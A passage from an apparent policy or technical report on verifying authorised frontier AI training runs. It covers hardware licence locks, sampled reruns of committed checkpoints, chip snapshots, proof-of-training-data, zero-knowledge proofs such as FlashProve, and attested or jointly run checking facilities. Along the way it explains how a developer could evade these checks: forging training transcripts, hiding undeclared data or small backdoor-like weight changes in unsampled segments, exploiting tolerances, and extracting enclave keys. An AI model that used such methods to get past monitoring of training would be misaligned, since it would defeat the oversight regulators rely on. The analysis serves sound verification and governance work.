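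Replacing old chips is the slow step in introducing new hardware. Petrie and Aarne calculate from Epoch AI's data on Nvidia's sales that a generation of chips remains useful for frontier training for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. If sales growth slows, old chips will matter for longer. They set 2027 as their target for large-scale deployment so that the hardware would be in the data centres companies are building this decade. By their own figures, built-in hardware begun in April 2025 would not displace older chips until the end of 2028 at the earliest. A chip maker that started in October 2026 would reach that point between mid-2030 and late 2034.

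Until then, the chips already sold can train models without anyone's permission. A firmware update could lock them, but only if their owners install it and raise the rollback counter so that the chips can't return to the old version. Petrie suggests making the update compulsory where governments have the power, and otherwise tying it to warranties or to permission to buy more chips. That would work on a large company that needs next year's chips, but not on a smuggler.

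According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, analysts estimate that more than a million of Nvidia's deliberately weakened chips have reached China through grey markets. A fiftieth of those would equal the number of chips in the example run, though they would be slower. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which calls for a global "pause button" for large training runs, therefore combines licensing with a chip registry and production limits.

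The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress, would do much less. According to CSIS, the "chip security mechanisms" it would require before export may include export certificates and location checks. Those would help to find smuggled chips, but they wouldn't make a chip in an American data centre wait for a regulator's permission.

### When the lock fails

A lock on every AI chip makes the signing keys a target for theft and sabotage. Petrie's 2025 paper recommends backing up the keys and using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft or loss affects only part of the stock.

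An attacker can also stop chips without compromising the keys, by cutting the connection to whoever issues the licences. If licences last for days, the parties have time to deliver new ones another way, even if they have to carry them in on a storage device. Hourly licences would let a regulator halt a dangerous run quickly, but would leave almost no time to do this.

Mistakes may be a bigger danger than attacks. A fault in the licence check could stop legitimate work on every chip of the same model at once. A fallback to 1% would at least keep the machines responsive while engineers found the fault. Petrie and colleagues describe a more generous "baseline ruleset" that always allows small clusters and specifically approved models to run. The ruleset would also limit the licence issuer's power, which is the main political objection to remote stops. But any loophole in these permanent rules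 would stay open, because an owner who benefits from it can decline the update that would close it.

### Licensing a chip or licensing a run

Petrie's licence specifies a chip, a number and an allowance, but not the training run, so a developer with 420,000 valid licences for an approved language model could use them to train something else. The cloud provider's gate has the same weakness, because the provider reserves chips based on a declaration but doesn't read the code.

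Petrie suggests in a 2025 paper that later security blocks could permit work only on approved models or workloads, but leaves the design to future research. To enforce FlexHEG's licences for particular runs, the guarantee processor would have to identify a run from the operations passing through it, but most large training runs look alike at that level because they are long series of matrix multiplications. Petrie and Aarne propose that the developer declare each operation as it happens and that the processor check these declarations by repeating a random sample of the operations. They estimate that the declaration language and checking system would take about 20 person-years to develop. Without such a system, a valid licence shows only that the parties allowed a chip to work, and they need the training records to find out what it worked on.

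## Comparing the developer's record with the regulator's

The regulator can use its side of the double record to find out what the licensed chips worked on. At fixed times during the run, the developer sends the regulator commitments to the latest checkpoint and to the data used since the previous one, but keeps the files. Later the regulator picks some stretches of the run, the developer opens the files for those stretches, and a separate group of machines repeats the training to check whether it gives the recorded result.

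Suppose the developer in the example run saves 10,000 checkpoints, one every 21 minutes, dividing the run into segments of 10^22 FLOP each. The regulator's 10,000 hashes, at 32 bytes each, take up 320 kilobytes. The developer has to store far more. Each checkpoint must include both the weights and the optimiser state (the running averages that help determine how far a training step moves each weight), because a rerun without the optimiser state would give different weights. At roughly 14 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes up 14 terabytes, and the whole set takes up 140 petabytes. If disks cost $20 a terabyte, that storage costs $2.8 million, or 2% of the cost of the run's chip-hours at $2 each.

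A check of one segment then goes as follows.

1. The regulator names a segment whose opening and closing checkpoints the developer has already committed to.
2. The developer supplies the opening checkpoint, the data, the code and the settings. The checking machines hash these files and compare the hashes with the commitments.
3. The machines load the opening checkpoint and train on the recorded data for the recorded number of steps.
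4. They compare the weights they get with the closing checkpoint.

Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, adds that the machine doing the rerun should never receive the closing checkpoint, because a compromised machine could return that checkpoint without doing the training. A small, simple computer holds the recorded result and makes the comparison.

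The developer must not be able to predict which segments the regulator will choose, or it would cheat only in the others. But the developer may suspect the regulator of choosing segments that reveal trade secrets. If each side commits to a random number and they combine the two numbers to choose the segments, neither side controls the choice.

### How many segments to check

A government that repeated every run in full would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined, as Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. Checking a random sample is much cheaper. If the developer has altered a fraction f of the segments and the regulator checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one altered segment is

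1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1% of the segments are altered and the regulator checks 300, the chance of catching at least one altered segment is 1 − 0.99^300, or 95%. Rerunning those 300 segments uses 3% of the run's compute. The formula allows the same segment to be picked twice, while the table's figures exclude repeats, which makes a noticeable difference only in the lower rows.

| Altered segments out of 10,000 | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
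|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 100 | 95% | 294 |
| 10 | 26% | About 2,590 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

Sampling is therefore good at catching a developer that cheats throughout the run but poor at catching one that cheats in only one segment. A single segment covers about 1.7 billion tokens, or roughly seven gigabytes of text, which is more than enough to hold an undeclared collection of software exploits.

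A 3% chance of detection deters cheating only if the penalty is large enough. Cankaya assumes that a cheater wants to stay hidden and will hold back if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain. At a 95% chance of detection, the penalty only has to be slightly larger than the gain, but at 3% it has to be more than 33 times the gain. If a hidden segment is worth $10 million to a company, the fine would have to be over $333 million, and nobody can impose that kind of fine on a rival state.

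With shorter segments, the regulator can reach the same confidence using less compute. If the run is divided into 100,000 segments, 300 checks still have a 95% chance of detecting changes to 1% of the run, at 0.3% of its compute, but the checkpoints would fill 1.4 exabytes. To save storage, Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer keep widely spaced checkpoints and, when challenged, retrain the chosen segment on its own cluster while saving closer ones for the regulator to check. But because the developer makes the new checkpoints after the challenge, it can put the whole discrepancy between one pair of them, even though it can't change the checkpoints at the segment's two ends. If the new checkpoints divide the segment into ten pieces and the regulator reruns one, it has a one-in-ten chance of picking the false piece.

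The regulator can carry out checks before the run is over. In the example, 300 checks spread over the run come to about 15 a week, and the regulator could require each week's checks to succeed before it renews the licences.

### Shavit's snapshots on the chip

Commitments from the developer's own software don't tie the record to any particular chip. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit proposes that the chips sample their own work.

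A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so the developer divides the weights among many chips, and each chip always holds an up-to-date piece, called a shard. At random moments the chip's firmware pauses the work, copies the shard to the developer's storage and hashes it. If the timing were predictable, the developer could swap in false weights just before each snapshot. The firmware either keeps the hash in memory that nothing else can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server the regulator trusts, which has to acknowledge it before the chip can resume.

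An inspector later visits a random selection of chips, or has the servers brought to a neutral site. The inspector confirms each chip's serial number, which also shows that the developer hasn't secretly sold the chip. The inspector then reads out the hashes and looks for signs of tampering with the chip's logging. For each hash, the developer has to produce the shard and a training transcript that leads to it. Nobody could guess a shard of millions of numbers, so a developer that can't produce the transcript has no innocent explanation for the hash.

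The number of inspections follows from the same arithmetic as before. The chance that a randomly chosen chip carries evidence of the run is

q = (chips in the run ÷ chips the developer owns) × (1 − e^(−rt)),

where r is the number of snapshots per chip per day and t is the number of days. Shavit uses one snapshot every ten days, so after 30 days a chip has a 95% chance of holding at least one. If the example developer owns 100,000 chips and uses 20,000, q is 0.19, and inspecting 11 chips gives a 90% chance of finding evidence.

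Inspectors have to do far more work when runs are smaller or the stock of chips is larger. Shavit imagines a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. To have a 90% chance of detecting a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to sample about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector sampled 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The developer gains little by using fewer chips for longer, because the inspectors then get more rounds of sampling. Stretching a run up to a hundredfold reduces the chance of detection by less than 5%.

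These guarantees apply only to runs at least twice as large as the limit. A snapshot from before the model reached the limit does not prove that the developer exceeded it, because the developer could have stopped training there. A regulator that wants to enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP should therefore calculate its inspections using a limit of 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Shavit warns that snapshots waste a lot of time if the whole cluster has to wait while one chip pauses. At one snapshot per chip every ten days, the example's 20,000 chips would together take one every 43 seconds. If each held up the run for a second, the developer would lose 2.3% of its time. Cutting the rate to one per chip every 100 days reduces the loss to 0.23%, which is worthwhile for a run this large even though the regulator then has to inspect 44 chips instead of 11.

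The harder problems are in the software. Different training programs keep the weights in different parts of memory, and the firmware has to find them. The same chips also do unrelated work such as climate modelling, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way for the chip to tell the difference. Until one exists, some chips have to be exempt, and the guarantee covers only the rest. The developer also has to keep transcripts for its small runs, because no one can tell from a single shard how large its run was.

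A shard is only part of a model, so a cheating developer might invent a different model that contains it. Shavit thinks this would be about as hard as faking a whole transcript, but bases this on intuition and gives no proof.

### From proof-of-learning to proof-of-training-data

Shavit took the idea of rerunning segments from proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021 to settle disputes over who owns a model. A thief has only the final weights, while the real owner can produce the transcript. The judge checks that the starting weights look random, reruns the training between some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, and accepts the claim if the results are close enough. Jia and colleagues tested this on image classifiers, the larger of which had roughly 25 million parameters, a forty-thousandth as many as the example model.

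Within a year, other researchers had found ways to fool it. Choi and colleagues recount that an attacker can choose supposedly random starting weights that are close to the stolen model and still pass the statistical tests. The attacker can also add calculated noise to the training data, or reorder the data, so that each training step moves the weights towards a chosen target. The rerun then succeeds because the attacker did train on those data.

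Authorisation makes the problem harder, because the developer already has a true transcript and wants to replace it with a false one. Proof-of-learning only has to defeat cheaters who use less computing power than the original training took, but a developer evading a treaty might be willing to use twice as much.

Choi and colleagues call their stricter version proof-of-training-data. It derives the starting weights and data order from the data, so the developer isn't free to choose them. The developer hashes every item, combines the hashes with a short number of its own choosing, and uses the result as the random seed. Changing one character in the data therefore changes the starting weights and reshuffles all the data. This prevents the developer from finishing a run on forbidden data and then searching for an innocent data set that leads to the same weights.

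The regulator can also test every segment using little compute. A language model briefly does better on text it has just seen than on similar text it hasn't, and the gap is usually largest at the first checkpoint after training on that text. The regulator takes 1% of the data from each segment and checks that the gap peaks at the right checkpoint. Together with the check on the seed, this uses 1.3% of the original training compute.

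The main experiments used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens with 18 checkpoints. Choi and colleagues simulated four kinds of deception.

| Deception | How it works | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Joins the start of one run to the end of another | A sudden jump in the weights, and no trace of the earlier data after it |
| Interpolation | Invents checkpoints between two real ones | The memory gap does not peak where it should |
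| Subtraction | Skips some of the declared data | A weaker memory gap, even with only 5% missing |
| Addition | Trains on undeclared data as well | An unusually large change in the weights, confirmed by a rerun |

The memory test can't detect added data, because the regulator doesn't have the undeclared text. In the experiment, the developer added either 50% more ordinary web text or 5% more computer code to one segment, and only the change in weights and the rerun revealed the addition. Choi and colleagues concede that a modest addition to a few segments would escape detection. A developer's best opportunity to cheat is therefore in a single segment, which random sampling is also likely to miss.

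Small changes to the weights, which could install a hidden backdoor, also go undetected. A developer might hide a large change by using smaller training steps than it reported. The seed gives no protection in reinforcement learning, but a developer that receives ordinary data in large batches can draw a new seed for each batch.

The main reason for caution is the small scale of the GPT-2 run, which by the usual formula took about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, 15 million times less than the example run. However, Choi and colleagues found the memory effect in published checkpoints of other models with up to a billion parameters, and it grew stronger with model size. The effect seemed weaker towards the end of training, when the steps are smaller.

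### Checking smaller pieces

A regulator with 600 chips, 3% of the developer's total, would need almost 12 hours to repeat even one 21-minute segment of the example run. More recent work tries to reduce the amount of training that a checker has to repeat.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for a customer who pays a cloud company to fine-tune a model to check that it did so as agreed. The system, AFTUNE, divides training into blocks, each covering some of the model's layers for some of the training steps, such as four layers for three steps. During training, the company records the values that enter and leave each block and sends the customer their hashes. The customer then picks blocks, and a protected processor at the company reruns only those. Neighbouring blocks share their boundary values, so a false value in one block also has to be consistent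 with the next. Jin and colleagues built the system and ran it on several open models.

AFTUNE would let a regulator check a trillion-parameter run without a cluster that could hold the whole model, but the boundary values would take up too much space to keep. If each layer passes on 16,000 two-byte numbers per token, plus the same amount in the backward direction, one boundary between layers produces about an exabyte over the example's 16.7 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens produces about six terabytes, which is manageable. For a full training run, the developer would have to discard the values and regenerate them when challenged. That works only if the recalculation gives exactly the same bits, because a hash can't show that two values are nearly equal.

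### Why honest results differ

A computer rounds the result of almost every calculation, so the order of additions can change the total. In the common 32-bit number format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, because the format can't store 100,000,001 and the computer rounds it down to 100,000,000. Subtracting first gives 1.

Training involves adding up very long lists of numbers, and the order of addition slightly affects the totals. Different chip models split the lists differently. The order can also change with a new version of a software library, or on the same chip if its parallel circuits finish in a different sequence. The regulator's 600 chips would also combine their partial results differently from the developer's 20,000. Each training step builds on the last, so these tiny differences grow, and Shavit notes that even two repetitions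 of the same run gradually diverge. Restarting every check from a saved checkpoint limits the drift to what builds up over 21 minutes of training.

The cleanest solution is software that fixes the order of every operation. Verde, a system from the company Gensyn, does this and uses 32-bit arithmetic. According to Cankaya, it achieves bitwise identical results for language models running on several kinds of Nvidia chip. Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* presents it as a way for clients to check outsourced training. Because Gensyn sells the system, an independent test on a large run would be more convincing.

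Exact agreement between different chip models would probably slow a frontier run considerably, since an H100 peaks at about 67 trillion standard 32-bit operations a second, compared with 990 trillion in the 16-bit format assumed in the example. Exact agreement between chips of the same model adds much less overhead. The American company Thinking Machines reports that deterministic software adds about 5%, and DeepSeek calls the overhead minimal. The regulator would need the same chip model as the developer and would have to reproduce the order in which the full cluster combined its results, but it could compare hashes without a tolerance. An overhead of 5% seems acceptable for a run expensive enough to need two signatures.

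### What a tolerance lets through

Without exact agreement, the parties have to decide how close is close enough. Choi and colleagues measure the gap between the recorded and the repeated result in proportion to how far the weights moved during the segment:

error = distance(A, B) ÷ average of distance(S, A) and distance(S, B),

where S is the opening checkpoint, A the recorded closing checkpoint and B the result of the rerun. To set the limit, the parties repeat some honest segments many times and see how much the results vary. They should do this on the actual chips and at several stages of training, because the movement shrinks towards the end while the rounding errors may not.

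Suppose a segment moves the weights by 10 units, honest reruns land 0.2 units apart (an error of 2%), and the parties set the limit at 3%, or 0.3 units. A cheating developer could then push the weights by an extra 0.2 units in any direction. The push and the rounding error would usually point in unrelated directions, so together they would come to about 0.28 units, which is within the limit.

The developer could do this in every segment, so a tolerance that looks tight for one segment can allow a large change over the whole run. After 10,000 segments, pushes in the same direction would add up to 2,000 units. If the honest movements pointed in unrelated directions, they would largely cancel out and carry the weights only about 1,000 units from the start. Real training would counteract some of the push, so these figures show the most a developer could gain.

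The regulator can recover much of this by recording each error's direction as well as its size. Genuine rounding errors should largely cancel out when averaged over 300 checks, leaving about 0.01 units in the example, but a constant push in one direction would still average 0.2 units.

A tighter limit raises the number of false alarms. If an honest segment fails one time in 1,000, then 300 checks of an entirely honest run have a 26% chance of producing at least one failure. The parties therefore can't treat a single failed rerun as proof of cheating.

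### What to do when the results don't match

Cankaya separates three kinds of failure. If the developer can't produce a file that hashes to its commitment, it fails the check outright. If the file is correct but the rerun gives a different result, the parties have to investigate, because the cause may be a false record or a technical fault. If the two sides' own checking machines give different results, neither result counts until the parties find out why.

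The second kind is harder to handle. If the parties treat every fault as a violation, false alarms will soon destroy the agreement, but if they accept every excuse, the checks won't deter anyone. Cankaya wants both sides to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly intrusive steps that ends with a decision on whether the mismatch came from error or malice, but doesn't specify the steps. For a training run, they might look like this.

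1. Both sides save the files, the results and an exact copy of the checking software before anyone tries again.
2. The checkers repeat the segment on the same machines and then on other machines of the same model. A passing fault in the checking equipment won't recur.
3. The developer and the regulator compare library versions, chip layouts and data order with the declaration, and correct any clerical error under both signatures.
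4. They find the first training step at which the results differ by more than the tolerance. With deterministic software, they can keep halving the segment, so a segment of 100 steps takes about seven comparisons.
5. The regulator checks the neighbouring segments and a new random sample. Three unexplained failures in 300 would suggest about 100 in the whole run.
6. If the cause is still unclear, the developer opens the sealed code and data for the disputed steps, and inspectors examine the chips that performed them.

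Chips occasionally give a wrong answer without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. If this innocent fault occurs during the original run, every honest rerun of the affected segment will disagree with the record. Meta attributed six interruptions to silent data corruption in 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips. At that rate, the example run would have about 20. Meta's figure includes only faults its engineers noticed. If 20 went unnoticed in the example run and each fell in a different segment, 300 checks would have a 45% chance of hitting at least one.

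A hardware fault should leave a different trace from hidden training. The fault would begin in one chip's calculations at one step, and the same chip may fail again under test, whereas undeclared data would alter the work of many chips at once. The developer should send the regulator a commitment to its fault log with each checkpoint, because a fault it reports only after a failed check is a weak excuse. Whenever it notices corruption, it should return to the last good checkpoint and repeat the segment. Doing that 20 times would add 0.2% to the run.

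The regulator can withhold the next licence while it investigates, but there should be a deadline, because a mismatch that is hard to explain would otherwise amount to a veto. If the parties can't explain the mismatch, the fairest remedy is usually to resume training from the last checkpoint before it. The developer then loses only a few days of training if the regulator checked the segment promptly. If the regulator doesn't find a problem from week three until week fifteen, the developer loses twelve weeks, so the weekly checks should concentrate on recent segments.

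For as long as either side can bring a complaint, both should keep the random numbers that selected the segment, the commitments and the files that opened them, both sets of results, the serial numbers of the chips, and a signed account of each step. The developer will want to delete its 140 petabytes of data as soon as the run is over. It should be able to delete most of the data on an agreed date, but it should keep the checkpoints on either side of any segment still in dispute.

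## Checking a run without handing over its secrets

To rerun even one segment, the regulator's machines need the segment's starting checkpoint, which is a full copy of the model. In the example run, the regulator holds only hashes until the first check, when it would receive a trillion weights, the training program and 1.7 billion tokens of data. A domestic regulator could promise secrecy, but its files would become worth stealing, and if a rival state did the checking, it would have the model.

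The parties can avoid this in three ways. The developer can prove mathematically that the result is correct, the rerun can take place inside a processor that hides its contents from its owner, or both sides can build a computing facility that neither controls alone.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. With a Schnorr signature, for example, anyone can check that the signer knows the private key, but the random nonce in each signature keeps the key hidden. In a proof about training, the secret would be the weights and data, and the statement would be that running the committed program on them gives the committed result.

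*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sets out what such a proof must achieve. An honest developer can always produce a proof the regulator accepts, while a cheating developer has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. The regulator learns nothing except that the statement is true, and checking the proof takes much less computing power than the original work.

Checking can take so little computation because it is often easier to detect a wrong answer than to calculate the right one. Most of the computation in training is matrix multiplication. Suppose the developer claims that C is the product of A and B, each with 16,384 rows and columns. Repeating the multiplication takes about 4.4 trillion individual multiplications. The regulator can instead choose a random column of numbers, r, and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes about 800 million multiplications. If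 C is wrong anywhere, the two results will almost certainly differ. A zero-knowledge system applies checks of this kind to numbers that stay hidden.

This shortcut fails for the numbers that AI chips produce. Computing A(Br) and Cr involves additions in different orders, so rounding makes the results differ even when the developer is honest. Most systems therefore prove the computation for a copy of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. This is a serious flaw for training, because the proof doesn't show what the chips did, which is what the regulator wants to know.

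The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimated that proving a training run takes roughly 500,000 times as much computation as the training itself. At that rate, the example developer's 20,000 chips would need about 200,000 years to prove its run.

### A June 2026 proposal for frontier training

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that both obstacles come from how earlier systems work. In their design, the proving software never repeats the training. During the run, the developer commits to six tables of intermediate numbers per layer at every step. When the regulator picks a step, the developer reruns it on its own chips and feeds the values to the proving software. The software checks that the values match the commitments and that a random sample of 4,605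 entries in each large matrix product is correct, including the chip's rounding. The regulator receives a proof of about 200 kilobytes, from which it can infer little more than the number of layers and the rough size of the model.

If at least 1% of the entries in a table are wrong, the chance that the sample misses them all is at most about 10^−20. The method is weaker against sparse changes. If 0.01% of the entries are wrong, it finds any of them only 37% of the time.

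The design has three types of proof. The first, the genesis proof, ties the declaration to a working system. The developer commits to its architecture, data and starting weights. The regulator then picks random items from the data, and the developer trains on them for one step and proves the result. Step proofs cover whichever later steps the regulator chooses. Each shows that the step followed the declared procedure and that any numbers passed between machines match the traffic recorded by a device the regulator trusts.

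The remaining type, the ex-ante attestation, turns a promise made before training into a condition on every step proof. For a compute limit, each proof carries a running total:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + compute used in step t, where F(t) must not exceed 10^26.

Once the total passes the limit, the developer can't produce a valid proof. The chips would still work, so the regulator would have to make the next licence depend on the proof. The same method could support a promise to use no reinforcement learning, or to limit the share of data flagged by a public classifier.

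Nobody has built this system, and its main figures are estimates. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect it to add about 2–10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters, or $2–10 million on a $100 million budget. Most of that comes from deterministic software, whose cost they extrapolate from a model with seven billion parameters on eight H100s. The estimate also leaves out a common arrangement in which several chips share each layer. Making communication between those chips deterministic currently cuts their bandwidth by 64–89%.

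Proving takes extra computation. By their figures, proving one full step of the 405-billion-parameter model would take about 7,200 chip-hours. Proving 300 steps would take 2.2 million, which is 3% of the example run's chip-hours and about as many as rerunning 300 segments would take. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a mix of challenges to use only a fraction of a percent of the training budget, so only a few of those challenges could cover a full step.

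"Split-Custody Verification for Authorising Large AI Training Runs" estimates that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, or until mid-2029, compared with six to ten years for custom verification chips. The schedule depends on solving thirteen open problems in proof methods, deterministic computing, trusted hardware, other kinds of training, and software tools. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust each weight. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of it for a full language model in the chips' own arithmetic. The first target is a model with a million parameters, a millionth as many as the example model, and failure would mean redesigning the protocol.

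The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models (such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2), which use only some of their parameters for each token. Even if the schedule holds, the first version would cover only part of many frontier runs.

Hardware faults could cause trouble sooner than the cryptography does. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of one silent data corruption per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. At those rates, the example run would have between 700 and 7,000 corruptions, far more than the 20 expected from Meta's figures. At the top of that range, about half of the 10,000 segments would contain an error, and an honest developer couldn't prove the affected steps. The regulator, which never sees the numbers, would struggle to tell a fault from fraud. Song (2026) also points out in *FlashProve-Next* that if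 a proof's failure depends on hidden values, each failure reveals something about them.

### What FlashProve has measured

Researchers have working proofs for inference, the use of a finished model to produce text. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype for proving that a particular model produced a particular reply. The provider commits to the weights once and can then attach a proof to each reply. A customer can check the proof without seeing the weights.

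Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives results for Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes up about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor with 24 threads checks it in 17 seconds. Producing a proof, however, takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as processing the same text with vLLM, a widely used program for running models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

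FlashProve is still much faster than an earlier system, VerInf. Infobae reports that VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model, whereas FlashProve needs about nine seconds at its measured speed of 110 tokens per second. Commercial interest is growing too. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes a start-up, Attestable, that announced $20 million in funding in August 2026 and reports its own early benchmarks.

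A regulator could use FlashProve to confirm that answers in a safety test came from the committed checkpoint. For a model like Maverick, producing proofs for 1,000 questions of 1,024 tokens each would take about two and a half hours on one H100, and checking them would take the regulator nearly five hours.

But FlashProve proves a version of the model that uses whole numbers and always picks the highest-scoring token. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies generated in the usual arithmetic matched that version at every token. A developer would have to run the tests on the whole-number version, which might behave slightly differently from the model the developer sells. The prototype also can't handle more than 1,024 tokens, doesn't hide the architecture, and might reveal information about the weights through the time it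 takes to produce a proof. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic doesn't guarantee that its paper, formally verified protocol and running code agree.

FlashProve does not verify how the model was trained. A developer could exceed its compute budget tenfold, train on banned data, and still produce valid proofs for every reply. Adapting it to training would require proving that backpropagation was done correctly and committing to new weights after every step. At FlashProve's overhead, proving even the forward calculations, about a third of the work, would occupy all the example's chips for roughly nine to thirteen years.

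*Sable* (2026) is not zero-knowledge, so a developer that used it on a secret model would leak the weights after about 20,000 proofs. Song's system proves the arithmetic that the chips actually use, but it checks only a sample. With its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Reducing that allowance to a tenth would make proofs take about 6.6 times as much computation.

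Despite its title, zkLLMPoT also proves an evaluation rather than the training. The developer commits to a checkpoint, the regulator then chooses the test, and the developer proves the model's score. This order prevents the developer from tuning the model to the questions. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the parts of the calculation that Liang and colleagues measured took 131 seconds to prove. The developer sees the questions, so the regulator has to write new ones for each test and may not want to use any that are dangerous in themselves.

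### Attestation from a locked processor

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a processor designed to stop the machine's owner from reading or changing its contents. The parties could rerun a segment inside one and release only the result. Before the developer sends its files, both parties need to check which program is inside, which they can do through attestation.

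1. In the factory, the chip maker puts a unique private key into the chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, the chip hashes its firmware and stores the hashes where later software can't rewrite them.
3. The operator loads the checking program into protected memory. The processor hashes the program, which then generates its own pair of keys.
4. The regulator sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
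5. The chip signs a report containing the hashes, the random number and the program's public key.
6. The regulator checks the signature and the chip maker's certificate, and compares the hashes with those of the approved versions.
7. The developer makes the same checks with its own random number, then encrypts the checkpoint, code and data so that only the attested program can read them.

AI servers combine ordinary processors with GPUs, so the parties need evidence from both. The program then reruns the segment and releases a signed "match" or "mismatch".

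The method adds little overhead because the chips do the original calculation at nearly full speed. Song cites tests on an H100 in which protection reduced inference throughput by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one. Training could slow down more because the chips exchange far more data.

The parties have to trust the chip maker instead of the mathematics. A thief, or a government with power over the chip maker, could misuse its signing key to produce a convincing report from a machine with no protection, just as they could misuse the key that signs firmware. Faulty firmware could have the same effect. An American regulator and an American developer may accept this, but China would be relying on Nvidia's honesty and the US government's restraint.

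Whoever houses the machine can also attack it physically, so a regulator could steal the developer's weights, or a developer could forge the reports sent to the regulator. According to noze, Nvidia doesn't claim that the H100's confidential mode withstands sophisticated physical attacks. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted Intel attestation keys with less than $1,000 of equipment connected to a server's memory.

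Products in 2026 cover groups of chips but not a whole frontier run. In January Nvidia announced that its Vera Rubin NVL72 system would extend this protection across a rack of 72 GPUs, including the links between them. The example's 20,000 chips would fill 278 such racks, and the regulator would have to establish that all their reports belonged to the same run. Recording what happened to data is also harder than protecting it, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that Nvidia's confidential computing can't yet hash the traffic between GPUs in one machine at the speed their scheme needs.

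A rack is better suited to checking because its roughly 20 terabytes of GPU memory could hold the example's entire 14-terabyte checkpoint. An exact rerun would be possible only if the developer had trained on the same kind of chip. Proving which model is running is easier still. *AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes such proof as technically tractable with current methods and commercially useful.

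### A facility that both sides trust

If neither side will let the other house the checking machines, the two sides can house them jointly. Harack and colleagues propose a "mutually verified data center" that runs checks on secret material and reveals only the agreed results. They assume a treaty might have to cover AI used by armies and intelligence agencies, so their plan has to work even when a state can't show the other side its code.

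Arms control has a small precedent. In a project that began in 2007, British and Norwegian specialists jointly designed a radiation detector for inspecting nuclear warheads. It shows only a green or red light, so the inspector learns whether the object has the agreed properties but doesn't see the measurements, which could reveal the weapon's design.

For the example run, the two sides might buy 660 chips from ordinary stock, mix up the deliveries, and choose 60 at random to take apart. If someone had tampered with 33 of the chips, the two sides would have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one had been altered, the chance would be 9%. Inspection also won't reveal a back door that the manufacturer built into every chip, because all the samples would look the same.

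The building therefore has to prevent leaks even if a chip inside it is compromised. The parties could shield it against radio signals, give it no outside network connection, guard it jointly, and destroy every storage device that leaves. A hidden program could still read the weights but would have no easy way to send them out.

Both sides would also read the checking software and compile it on their own computers. If the resulting files have the same hash, neither side has secretly changed the code. They also have to inspect the outputs, because a rigged program could leak one bit of the weights per check by reporting a mismatch whenever that bit was 1. Chip firmware is harder to vet, because manufacturers rarely publish its source code.

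The 600 remaining chips would cost $24 million at about $40,000 each, not counting the building, guards and inspections. They could serve many runs, but they would take about 145 days to check 300 segments. The developer also has to deliver 14 terabytes for each check, which favours a site near its data centre over one in a neutral country.

The facility can check only the records it receives, so Harack and colleagues would also install special-purpose verification hardware in the data centres that do the training. They judge that states can't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. The facility would need less new cryptography than a zero-knowledge proof of training, but rival governments would have to cooperate to design, buy and run it day to day. A regulator and a developer in the same country could use attested machines much sooner.

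### Which claims a regulator could check now

To check a claim that the data set excludes certain material, an attested machine could scan all the data and report only whether it found banned material. A classifier with 100 million parameters could read all 16.7 trillion tokens of the example's data using about 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP, a third of the compute in one segment. The scan would cover only the declared data, so the regulator would still need reruns to look for undeclared additions.

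The methods in the table are possible with existing technology, though nobody has combined them for a frontier run. If a rerun needs more chips than an enclave can protect, the regulator has to either use ordinary machines and see the files, or wait for a joint facility.

| Claim | Method that could support it now | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The run stayed within its compute budget | Chip-hour records, with sampled reruns on attested machines | Doesn't count chips missing from the records |
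| The declared data contain no banned material | A full scan of the committed data on an attested machine | The classifier may miss some material |
| The developer added no undeclared data | Sampled reruns on attested machines | Likely to miss a change to one segment |
| The developer ran the agreed evaluation on the committed checkpoint | The test program and checkpoint on an attested machine | Depends on the chip maker and physical security |
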